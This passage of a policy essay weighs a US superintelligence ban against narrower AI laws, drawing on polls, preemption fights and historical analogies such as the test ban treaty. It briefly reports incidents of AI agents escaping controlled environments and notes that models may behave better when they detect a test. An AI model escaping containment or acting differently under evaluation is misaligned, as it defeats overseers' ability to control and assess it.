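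Several groups that work mainly on narrow bills also signed the *Declaration*. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) lists Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI among the endorsers, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation signed as an individual. The two camps therefore agree much more on the *Declaration*'s wording than on any statute. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, signed the *Declaration* himself in the spring but declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar bill in the autumn.

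Conservatives may find the bill's new cabinet department harder to accept than its prison terms. The *Declaration* asks for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed it. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who helped Beck with a book shares nearly all of Sanders's fears about AI but expects to disagree with him about solutions. He is reluctant to call for any new regulation and worries that sweeping rules would freeze innovation. A bill that enforced a superintelligence ban through the criminal courts, without a licensing agency, might keep more people like him in the coalition, but it would be harder to enforce because prosecutors cannot monitor training runs.

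American temperance campaigners faced this problem a century ago. The Anti-Saloon League judged politicians of both parties on how they voted on alcohol and little else. It brought together Protestant churches, progressive reformers, employers who wanted sober workers and people hostile to immigrants. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many supporters assumed that beer and light wine would stay legal. Later that year Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. Many people who had wanted to close saloons found they had also outlawed beer with dinner, and the country repealed Prohibition in 1933. Supporters of a superintelligence ban would probably argue over the definition earlier, because a bill has to define what it bans before Congress votes.

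### Two answers to China

At the Assembly, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with regulation at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He would sell no chips to China and, WKAR reports, expel all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

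Sanders and Bannon could still support some of the same measures. Besides diplomacy, the Sanders-Casar bill calls for export controls, which Bannon would presumably welcome. A treaty would be harder for them to agree on, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit each other's data centres and compare methods, and Bannon wants to end exchanges of technology and knowledge between the two countries. The coalition might therefore hold together for a domestic pause but split over ratifying a treaty.

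Bannon's approach may still be more useful with Republicans in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". A Republican who shares that worry might accept a domestic pause if the United States also cut off China's supply of chips, because the country would lose less of its lead. That Republican has less reason to trust a treaty that Sanders recommends. But China would have little incentive to join a halt while the United States was trying to cripple its industry, so the version of the ban that attracts Republicans could be worse at preventing superintelligence worldwide.

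### Companies and committee members

Narrow bills attract supporters whom a ban would drive away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta endorsed or welcomed California's SB 53, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to promote a joint California ballot measure on chatbots and children. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 each began with sponsors from both parties. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up such bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. Supporters of a ban also cite these incidents.

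Some campaigners take a company's support as a sign that a bill is too weak, and they have some reason to. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so complying would require little change. A large company may also like a rule that smaller rivals find expensive. The *Declaration* says that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and many of its signatories would see OpenAI's approval of a bill as evidence of such influence. An endorsement that helps a bill through committee could therefore drive some campaigners away.

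However, companies can have better reasons for supporting regulation. A developer that already publishes its safety plans may worry that competitors will save money by publishing nothing, and a law would make those competitors publish theirs too. SB 53 also applies to the companies that endorsed it, and the attorney general can penalise them if they break promises they once made voluntarily.

Tobacco regulation shows what campaigners can end up conceding for a company's support. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. Leading health groups also supported the bill, which gave the agency real powers, including authority over ingredients and new products. But it forbade the agency to ban cigarettes or cut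 their nicotine to zero. Campaigners who negotiate an AI law with the companies should look for a similar clause, because it would do little harm to an audit scheme but would seriously obstruct a later ban.

A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have placed some company leaders between the two camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Amodei wants slower development, which almost no narrow bill would achieve, but he does not ask for a ban.

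Both camps can use the company leaders' plan. A ban campaigner can tell a senator that even the builders want to slow down, and an audit campaigner can offer to make the outside evaluators a legal requirement. The plan may need legislation anyway, because competitors who agree to slow their work risk breaking antitrust law. The company leaders have had less effect on the administration. WKAR reports that Trump responded within days by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and Johnson has said that companies, rather than Congress, should police safety.

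### What people tell pollsters

Campaigners for a ban often quote a figure of 64%, from a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. The figure combines people who think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who think nobody should ever develop it. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding.

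The institute asked a similar question of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, this time using the word "prohibited". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. Of those polled, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

The table sets these results beside other polls with different questions.

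| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said only once proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | Should superintelligence be prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public support? | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
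| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe? | 66% chose standards, 21% the ban |
| NBC News exit poll | Voters in the November 2026 elections | How important were AI and data centres to your vote for Congress? | 23% said crucial, 33% major |

Support for a ban falls from 69% to 21% when voters can choose mandatory standards instead. The bans in the two questions also differ in scope, since the AI Policy Institute's starts just above today's systems, but the option of standards probably accounts for much of the gap. In the same survey, 82% wanted companies to prove they could control smarter-than-human AI before building it, so most people who preferred standards to a ban also liked the idea behind the ban. They seem to want superintelligence held back and to believe that standards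 could do it.

People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no opposing one, which may have raised the 69% somewhat. The Future of Life Institute did use opposing statements elsewhere in its poll, but they were unevenly matched. One described a future in which AI serves people, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies are accountable for harm. The other described fast progress with few rules, in which markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%. A voter who cared only about children's safety would have had to choose it, so this result is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence.

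None of the questions about superintelligence mentioned China. The AI Policy Institute included China in a June 2024 survey of about 1,000 people, reported by Time. Only 23% wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Half wanted it to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and testing requirements that would stop other countries from building such systems. This suggests that mentioning China does not by itself make most Americans want to race. But the more popular option let America keep its lead. Asking whether the United States should pause while China continues would be a better test of the Sanders-Casar bill, and the answer could be quite different.

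The polls also leave out what people would give up. Tom's Hardware reports that when Ansari posted on X after the elections calling for a ban and a pause, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI might help researchers save his life. If a ban had a real chance of passing, an industry campaign against it would surely put patients like him on television, and support for the ban would likely fall.

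### How much the issue matters to voters

Voters can support a ban without it affecting how they vote. AI does seem to affect votes now, since 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the result doesn't show how many were thinking about superintelligence. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the question as being about data centres, and reports that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major". Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same result as covering AI and data centres together. A voter angry about her electricity bill, one afraid of extinction, and a builder who hoped for work on a new site could all have given the same answer.

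Voters could also name several major factors. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Before the election, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, though voters worried more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

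The low priority voters give AI is a bigger obstacle to a ban than to an audit bill. Legislators can pass a technical bill that few voters notice if the companies do not object strongly. But they would probably have to fear losing their seats before they passed a ban that the industry was determined to stop.

### Why people voted against data centres

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Some measures were bans, while others limited energy use, required a public vote before construction or only advised officials. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Trackers count the measures differently, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* includes a Kansas measure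 on battery storage.

The votes on the 41 data centre measures are weak evidence of support for stopping superintelligence. Opponents had to organise to get a measure on the ballot, so the voters who decided these measures were probably more hostile to data centres than average. A town can also refuse a data centre without losing the benefits of AI, because the developer can build it elsewhere.

In the August 2026 survey reported in the Talking Points Memo article, 65% of 1,000 American adults opposed building a data centre in their community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life, such as noise, and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, the only one of these reasons that a superintelligence campaigner would recognise.

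A CBS News exit poll gives some reason to think the connection is closer than that. Most voters in the poll believed that AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Someone who complains about a data centre's water use may also be uneasy about AI, and might listen to a campaigner who explained the larger danger.

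A voter who is angry about her electricity bills might stop listening once that complaint is dealt with. The White House has asked large data-centre operators to sign a pledge to protect households from higher electricity costs, and has required AI data centres to pay energy dividends to local communities. These steps came too late to help Republicans in November. If they work by 2028, a campaign that relied on anger about bills could lose many of its supporters even though the danger from superintelligence hasn't changed. ControlAI avoids this risk by refusing to campaign on data centres, but it also gives up the part of the backlash that wins elections.

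### Progressive sponsors

Sanders told the Assembly that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue and is "as American as apple pie". In the same speech he called Trump's ignorance about it "truly embarrassing". Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress are urging possible Democratic presidential candidates to support the ban. Sanders has also proposed public ownership of half of America's AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American. A Republican who fears superintelligence may hesitate to vote for a ban that looks like the first part of that programme.

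Republican voters are not the main obstacle so far. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 73% of Trump voters chose the statement in favour of human control, compared with 89% of Harris voters. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once promised to make his state the centre of AI development, but this year he stopped issuing permits for data centres. But most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed data centres nearby and still voted for Republican candidates, so their representatives have little reason to defy Trump on the subject.

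Climate policy in the United States also once drew support from both parties. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called it one of the dumbest things he had done in recent years. Sanders and Bannon have shared a stage, but their agreement may not last either. Narrow bills are somewhat protected from this because a Republican who sponsors one has a public stake in its success, whereas Bannon holds no office and cannot vote on legislation.

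Restricting AI shows signs of becoming a left-wing cause elsewhere. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. They also used it to record whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model's labels mostly matched those of a human coder who checked 538 speeches.

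Radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work in roughly 90% of speeches that took a clear view, and mainly wanted to regulate or restrict it. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties described it as an opportunity in at least 80% of such speeches and wanted governments to encourage adoption. Radical-right parties did much the same, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Social democrats described AI as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often but leaned towards adoption. Sanders fits this pattern well, but Bannon is an exception.

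However, the study covers AI and work, and a politician may welcome AI in offices while fearing superintelligence. It also groups moratoriums with safeguards and workers' right to be consulted, so it cannot show whether the left prefers bans to narrower laws. It mostly uses speeches from lower houses, which leaves out Sanders and the rest of the Senate, and its data end before the incidents of summer 2026.

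Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties spoke more about opportunity, and less about threats and regulation, than opposition parties of the same political family. They did not compare the same parties before and after taking office, so the difference may have other causes. But governments are held responsible for growth and investment, so Democrats who demand a pause while Trump is president may be less keen on one if they win the White House in 2028.

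## Whether narrow laws lead to stronger ones

Many people who campaign for narrow bills are counting on the fact that a law stays in force until someone repeals it, even if the coalition that passed it breaks up within a year. They do not expect an audit law to prevent superintelligence by itself, but they hope it will make stronger laws easier to pass. Political scientists call this kind of effect policy feedback. A law creates agencies, information, supporters and opponents, all of which affect what legislators do next.

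The feedback can also make stronger laws harder to pass. In the earlier invented example, a narrow law's value doubled if it made a later ban 2 percentage points more likely, and fell to zero if it made the ban 2 points less likely. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

### What a narrow law leaves behind

Supporters of narrow bills would like AI law to develop as American drug regulation did. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly forbade false labels, so a company could sell a dangerous medicine if the label was accurate. The government chemists who enforced the act learned what it failed to cover. In 1933 officials of the Food and Drug Administration, which had grown out of the chemists' office, exhibited harmful products they could not take off the market, including an eyelash dye that could blind its users. Reporters called the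 exhibition the Chamber of Horrors. The officials also helped draft a stronger law, which Congress passed in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

An AI office could develop in a similar way. Its staff would read incident reports, learn which companies cut corners and discover which powers the office lacked. A legislator who wanted to go further could ask them what to put in her bill. She would also be asking her colleagues only to extend an agency's powers, which is a smaller step than creating an agency.

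Each kind of narrow rule could help to bring about a later halt in its own way.

| Narrow rule | What it leaves behind | How it could lead to a halt | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A record of failures | A frightening incident becomes public and legislators respond | No incident happens in time, or nobody notices it |
| Tests and audits | Measurements of what models can do | A later law orders a halt when a model reaches a listed ability | Models behave better when they detect a test |
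| Published safety plans | Promises that outsiders can check | Broken promises discredit self-regulation | Companies publish vague plans |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who can speak safely | Insiders reveal what companies have hidden | Employees stay silent, or know of nothing alarming |
| Notice of large training runs | A list of who is training what | Inspectors know where to enforce a halt | Officials learn of a run but cannot act |
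| Security against theft | Models that rivals cannot easily copy | Governments worry less that a rival will catch up during a halt | Skilled state hackers get in anyway |
| Chip export controls | Records of who buys the chips | Rivals slow down, which makes a joint halt easier to negotiate | Other countries build their own chip industries |

Requiring notice of training runs does the least by itself, but a regulator could not enforce a halt without it. Incident reports and whistleblowers could change minds sooner if they had something alarming to reveal, as they plainly would have in 2026. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies can ignore this request, but under a reporting law they could be fined for failing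 to report incidents.

### The reporting duty in Biden's executive order

People who favour small steps used to cite the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. Supporters pointed out that the government would now have staff to collect this information and the legal authority to demand it. Congress or a later president could expand that arrangement instead of inventing one. Officials would gain experience, and people would come to see it as normal for the government to know what the companies were building. One advocate argued that campaigners would be in a better position by 2029 if they had won a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026.

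President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it. The revocation ended the compulsory reports, which were the part of the order that mattered most to the argument.

Some of the order's effects lasted longer. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute to carry out part of the order's work. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A House draft of June 2026 would have written the centre into law and given it $300 million over three years. This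 is close to what advocates of small steps predicted, since legislators who wanted an AI regulator started with an existing office.

The threshold of 10^26 operations also survived. The California and New York laws and S. 2938 all use it. So do the FRONTIER Act and a failed Utah bill, HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Agreement on the number is a small achievement, but it has removed one source of dispute among drafters.

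### Whether statutes last longer

A statute would have been harder to remove than the order. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in January 2025, and repealing a law would normally have taken 60 votes. But a president who dislikes a statute can enforce it weakly, and Congress can keep the law while closing the office that carries it out. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science, then stopped funding it in 1995. The office closed, although the 1972 act remains law.

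A president can't revoke a state law with a signature, but state politicians can weaken or repeal it. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Legislators postponed it, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

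A law is most vulnerable to repeal before it takes effect, when companies can already see what it will cost them and nobody has yet benefited from it. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. By then, companies will have hired people and written procedures to comply with SB 53, so they will have less reason to fight for its repeal and may prefer that their competitors in other states face the same duties.

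### Whether one law satisfies legislators

Regulation fatigue is the loss of interest in passing further rules once some exist. A senator who has voted for audits can tell worried voters that she has dealt with AI, and her party's leaders may think the Senate has spent enough time on the subject.

Experiments on climate policy suggest that this worry is reasonable. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax was lower when participants could also choose a much weaker measure, which would automatically enrol households in renewable energy plans unless they opted out. The researchers think the weak measure gave participants false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They removed the effect by explaining how little the weak measure would achieve and making the tax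 look less costly.

Congress can also leave a weak law unchanged for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict dangerous chemicals, but the agency had to justify each restriction in great detail and often had no safety data from the manufacturers. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban. Almost everyone who worked with the act knew it had failed, but Congress did not overhaul it until 2016.

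Some people who know Washington conclude from such delays that a movement that gets one AI law in a decade should ask for as much as it can. They argue that Congress now passes few bills, and that many of those are very large. Their opponents point to farm lobbyists, who make friends in both parties and win billions in subsidies year after year without ever making one enormous demand. But farmers can go back for more because Congress has to renew the farm programmes regularly, and it would not have to renew an AI law with no end date.

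Companies may also learn to comply only on paper. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to civil rights laws by setting up complaints procedures and diversity offices, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. An AI company could likewise use the safety plan, auditor and incident hotline required by a narrow law to argue to legislators that it needn't stop training larger models.

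An audit law would also create a new interest group, the auditing firms. The June 2026 draft would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. The firms would want stricter and more frequent audits, which would help campaigners for narrow bills. But the firms would probably oppose a ban, because they would lose their best customers.

### What small requests do to people

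Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, a question similar to whether small laws lead to large ones. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a huge, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Of those who heard this request alone, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Researchers named this the foot-in-the-door effect. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as supporters of the cause.

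The effect is much weaker on average. Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) pooled the experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* and found a small effect overall. Nearly half the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps explain why. The technique works better when people carry out the first request and when someone tells them they are helpful. It can backfire when the same person asks for the second favour straight after the first.

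These experiments are weak evidence about legislatures. The householders were individuals doing favours for a stranger, with no lobbyist urging them to refuse. Congress decides by majority, its members change every two years, and they often vote for a first law because someone has assured them that it goes no further. The psychology might apply to one state senator who votes for a transparency law, is proud of it and comes to think of AI safety as her issue. That would be useful to campaigners, but her next vote would be better evidence of it than an experiment with lawn signs. Research on the door-in-the-face technique also supports the opposite order, with the larger request first.

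### The fight over state laws

Supporters of stronger rules have most to fear from a weak federal law that overrides state laws. In 2003, for example, California passed a law against sending unsolicited commercial email without the recipient's consent. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of California's law and let companies send such email until the recipient objected.

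Republicans have tried several times since 2025 to override state AI laws, and the proposals have become narrower.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Similar language for the defence bill | Enforcement of state AI laws | Failed |
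| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but it threatens states with lawsuits and loss of funds | EPIC disputes the president's authority |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws the administration considers too burdensome | No statute so far |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Laws on how companies develop AI, for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | In committee |
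| November 2026 | Lori Trahan's revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Full text not yet published |

The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final votes. Blackburn said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections, MeriTalk reports.

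This vote is some of the best evidence that narrow AI laws can affect later ones. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators opposed the moratorium because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. These laws had nothing to do with superintelligence, but they gave conservative senators something to defend, which helped keep stricter state laws on frontier models possible.

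Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but their attempt to use the defence bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress. His December order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

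The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to introduce it again. Despite opposing the administration on AI regulation, he later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Other issues may have decided that race.

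The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June offered audits and safety plans in return for a three-year freeze on state laws, the trade that supporters of strong laws had feared. Public Citizen, a consumer group, condemned the draft in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* for leaving oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court.

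The sponsors gave way in the FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, which would override new state duties only in the three areas it regulates itself. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's November revision went further by making the federal rules a minimum, or "floor". In this case, the critics improved a narrow bill by threatening to oppose it, without having to demand a ban.

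The June draft would probably have stopped California from banning the development of superintelligence. The July version might not, because a ban may not count as a rule about transparency, audits or reporting, though a company's lawyers would surely argue that it does. Under Trahan's floor, a ban should survive if a court agrees that it is "more protective" than the federal law. The outcome would be easier to predict if Congress specified who decides whether a state law is more protective.

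Overriding state laws may get harder as more of them pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a technology trade group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". The fight over the moratorium has also made legislators suspicious. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute says in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that opponents call even a limited proposal a gift to big technology companies before anyone has discussed what it does.

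After the Democrats' victories in November, Congress is far less likely to override state laws, according to National Law Review. The new majority may not pass a federal safety law either. Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, expects Democrats to reject any bill that broadly overrides state laws and Trump to reject any bill that leaves them in place. Evan Swarztrauber, a consultant, believes the two sides could still agree to override state laws on safety testing alone. Such a compromise might look modest to most voters, but it would stop states from requiring tests for catastrophic risks, a power that supporters of narrow AI safety laws want states to have.

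Under the June draft, both the freeze on state laws and the main federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He is right that a great deal could happen in that time, but campaigners should not dismiss this safeguard, because an end date also forces Congress to come back to the subject.

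A similar deadline helped campaigners against smoking. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on cigarette packets and stopped states and federal regulators from requiring anything stronger. The law's limit on federal regulators' power over advertising was due to end in July 1969. As the date approached, one agency proposed a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising and another revived its plan for tougher warnings. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, in an act that President Nixon signed in 1970. But the act also protected the companies by permanently barring states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that it blocked some lawsuits from smokers who said the companies had not warned them properly.

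### The partial test ban

In the early 1960s campaigners in many countries wanted to end all nuclear tests. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a complete ban but disagreed about inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

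The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 presented it as a first step. Its preamble says that the parties seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and will continue negotiating to that end. The preamble to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 refers to this aim. President Kennedy also promised the Senate to improve the country's ability to detect tests, and better seismic monitoring later made a complete ban easier to verify. A supporter of narrow AI laws could reasonably say that the first treaty led to the second.

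The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came 33 years after the partial ban of 1963, and it still has not entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The three original parties to the 1963 treaty carried out about twice as many tests after it as before. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) reports that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1964. One of several reasons Boyer gives, along with the war in Vietnam, is that the treaty made the danger seem smaller. Campaigners had spent years warning parents about radioactive fallout in children's milk. Once the tests moved underground, most of the fallout stopped, but the arms race continued where few people could see it.

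The treaty also strengthened some opponents of a complete ban. To win over his generals and the Senate, Kennedy promised an energetic programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. In 1978 the directors of the two main laboratories urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban. The treaty's rules were another obstacle, because any amendment needs the approval of all three original parties. When other members called a conference in 1991 to turn the partial ban into a complete one, the United States and Britain could block the change.

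Historians can't say whether the world would have had a complete ban on nuclear tests sooner without the partial one. The dispute over inspections had already stopped the complete ban in 1963, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve one. Campaigners probably gave up little that year by accepting the partial treaty, but they may have lost more afterwards as their supporters drifted away.

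An AI law could have the same effect if it dealt with the harms people notice most, such as higher electricity bills, while companies kept training larger models out of public view. An incident-reporting law is less likely to do this because it keeps producing news about the remaining danger.

### The landmine protocol

The landmine campaign moved from a weak agreement to a ban in 19 months. In May 1996, governments adopted a protocol in Geneva that let armies keep using anti-personnel mines if metal detectors could find them and if the mines either destroyed themselves or lay in marked, fenced areas. States could postpone some of these requirements for up to nine years. Countries signed the complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997.

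The protocol came first, but it didn't create the campaign for a total ban, which a coalition of charities had been demanding since 1992. *To Walk Without Fear* (1998), edited by Maxwell Cameron, Robert Lawson and Brian Tomlin, describes how frustration with the Geneva talks led sympathetic governments to start again elsewhere. The Geneva talks worked by consensus, so any country could block a stronger text. Canada instead invited countries that already wanted a ban, and at the final negotiations in Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle disputes.

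Negotiating the protocol did help in some ways, because it brought diplomats, soldiers and campaigners together for months and showed which governments wanted to go further. An earlier American law had also set an example. In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy persuaded Congress to amend the defence bill to halt exports of anti-personnel mines for one year. Congress extended the halt, and other countries announced their own.

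The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the Ottawa treaty. Landmine campaigners could accept that, because every country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer. A superintelligence ban would need the United States and China, because without them it would leave out nearly everyone able to build superintelligence. To move as fast as the landmine campaign, campaigners for a ban would have to use its method, which let the most important countries stay out.

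In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the Ottawa treaty. They remain bound by the 1996 protocol, so they may lay mines again but must follow its rules on detection, marking and self-destruction. The weaker agreement proved useful when support for the stronger one declined. Similarly, if a future Congress repealed a superintelligence ban because it feared China, an older audit law might still be in force.

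### Which narrow laws grew

The length of time between a narrow law and a stronger one varied enormously in these cases.

| Narrow law | Stronger law | Years between them | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Proof of safety before sale, 1938 | 32 | Officials publicised the gaps, and a disaster followed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Comprehensive treaty, 1996 | 33 | The visible harm fell and opponents kept a veto |
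| Cigarette warnings, 1965 | Ban on broadcast advertising, 1970 | 5 | The limit on federal regulators expired |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Overhaul, 2016 | 40 | The agency lacked data and had to justify every restriction |
| Landmine protocol, 1996 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Under 2 | Campaigners moved to talks where opponents had no veto |

These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot prove a rule, and some of the stronger laws might have passed anyway. But they suggest that narrow laws are more likely to lead to stronger ones when officials or campaigners keep showing what the law has failed to fix, when opponents cannot easily stop others from going further, and when there is a deadline. Laws stalled when they removed the visible part of the harm, or when a regulator had to prove a danger without the power to collect the evidence.

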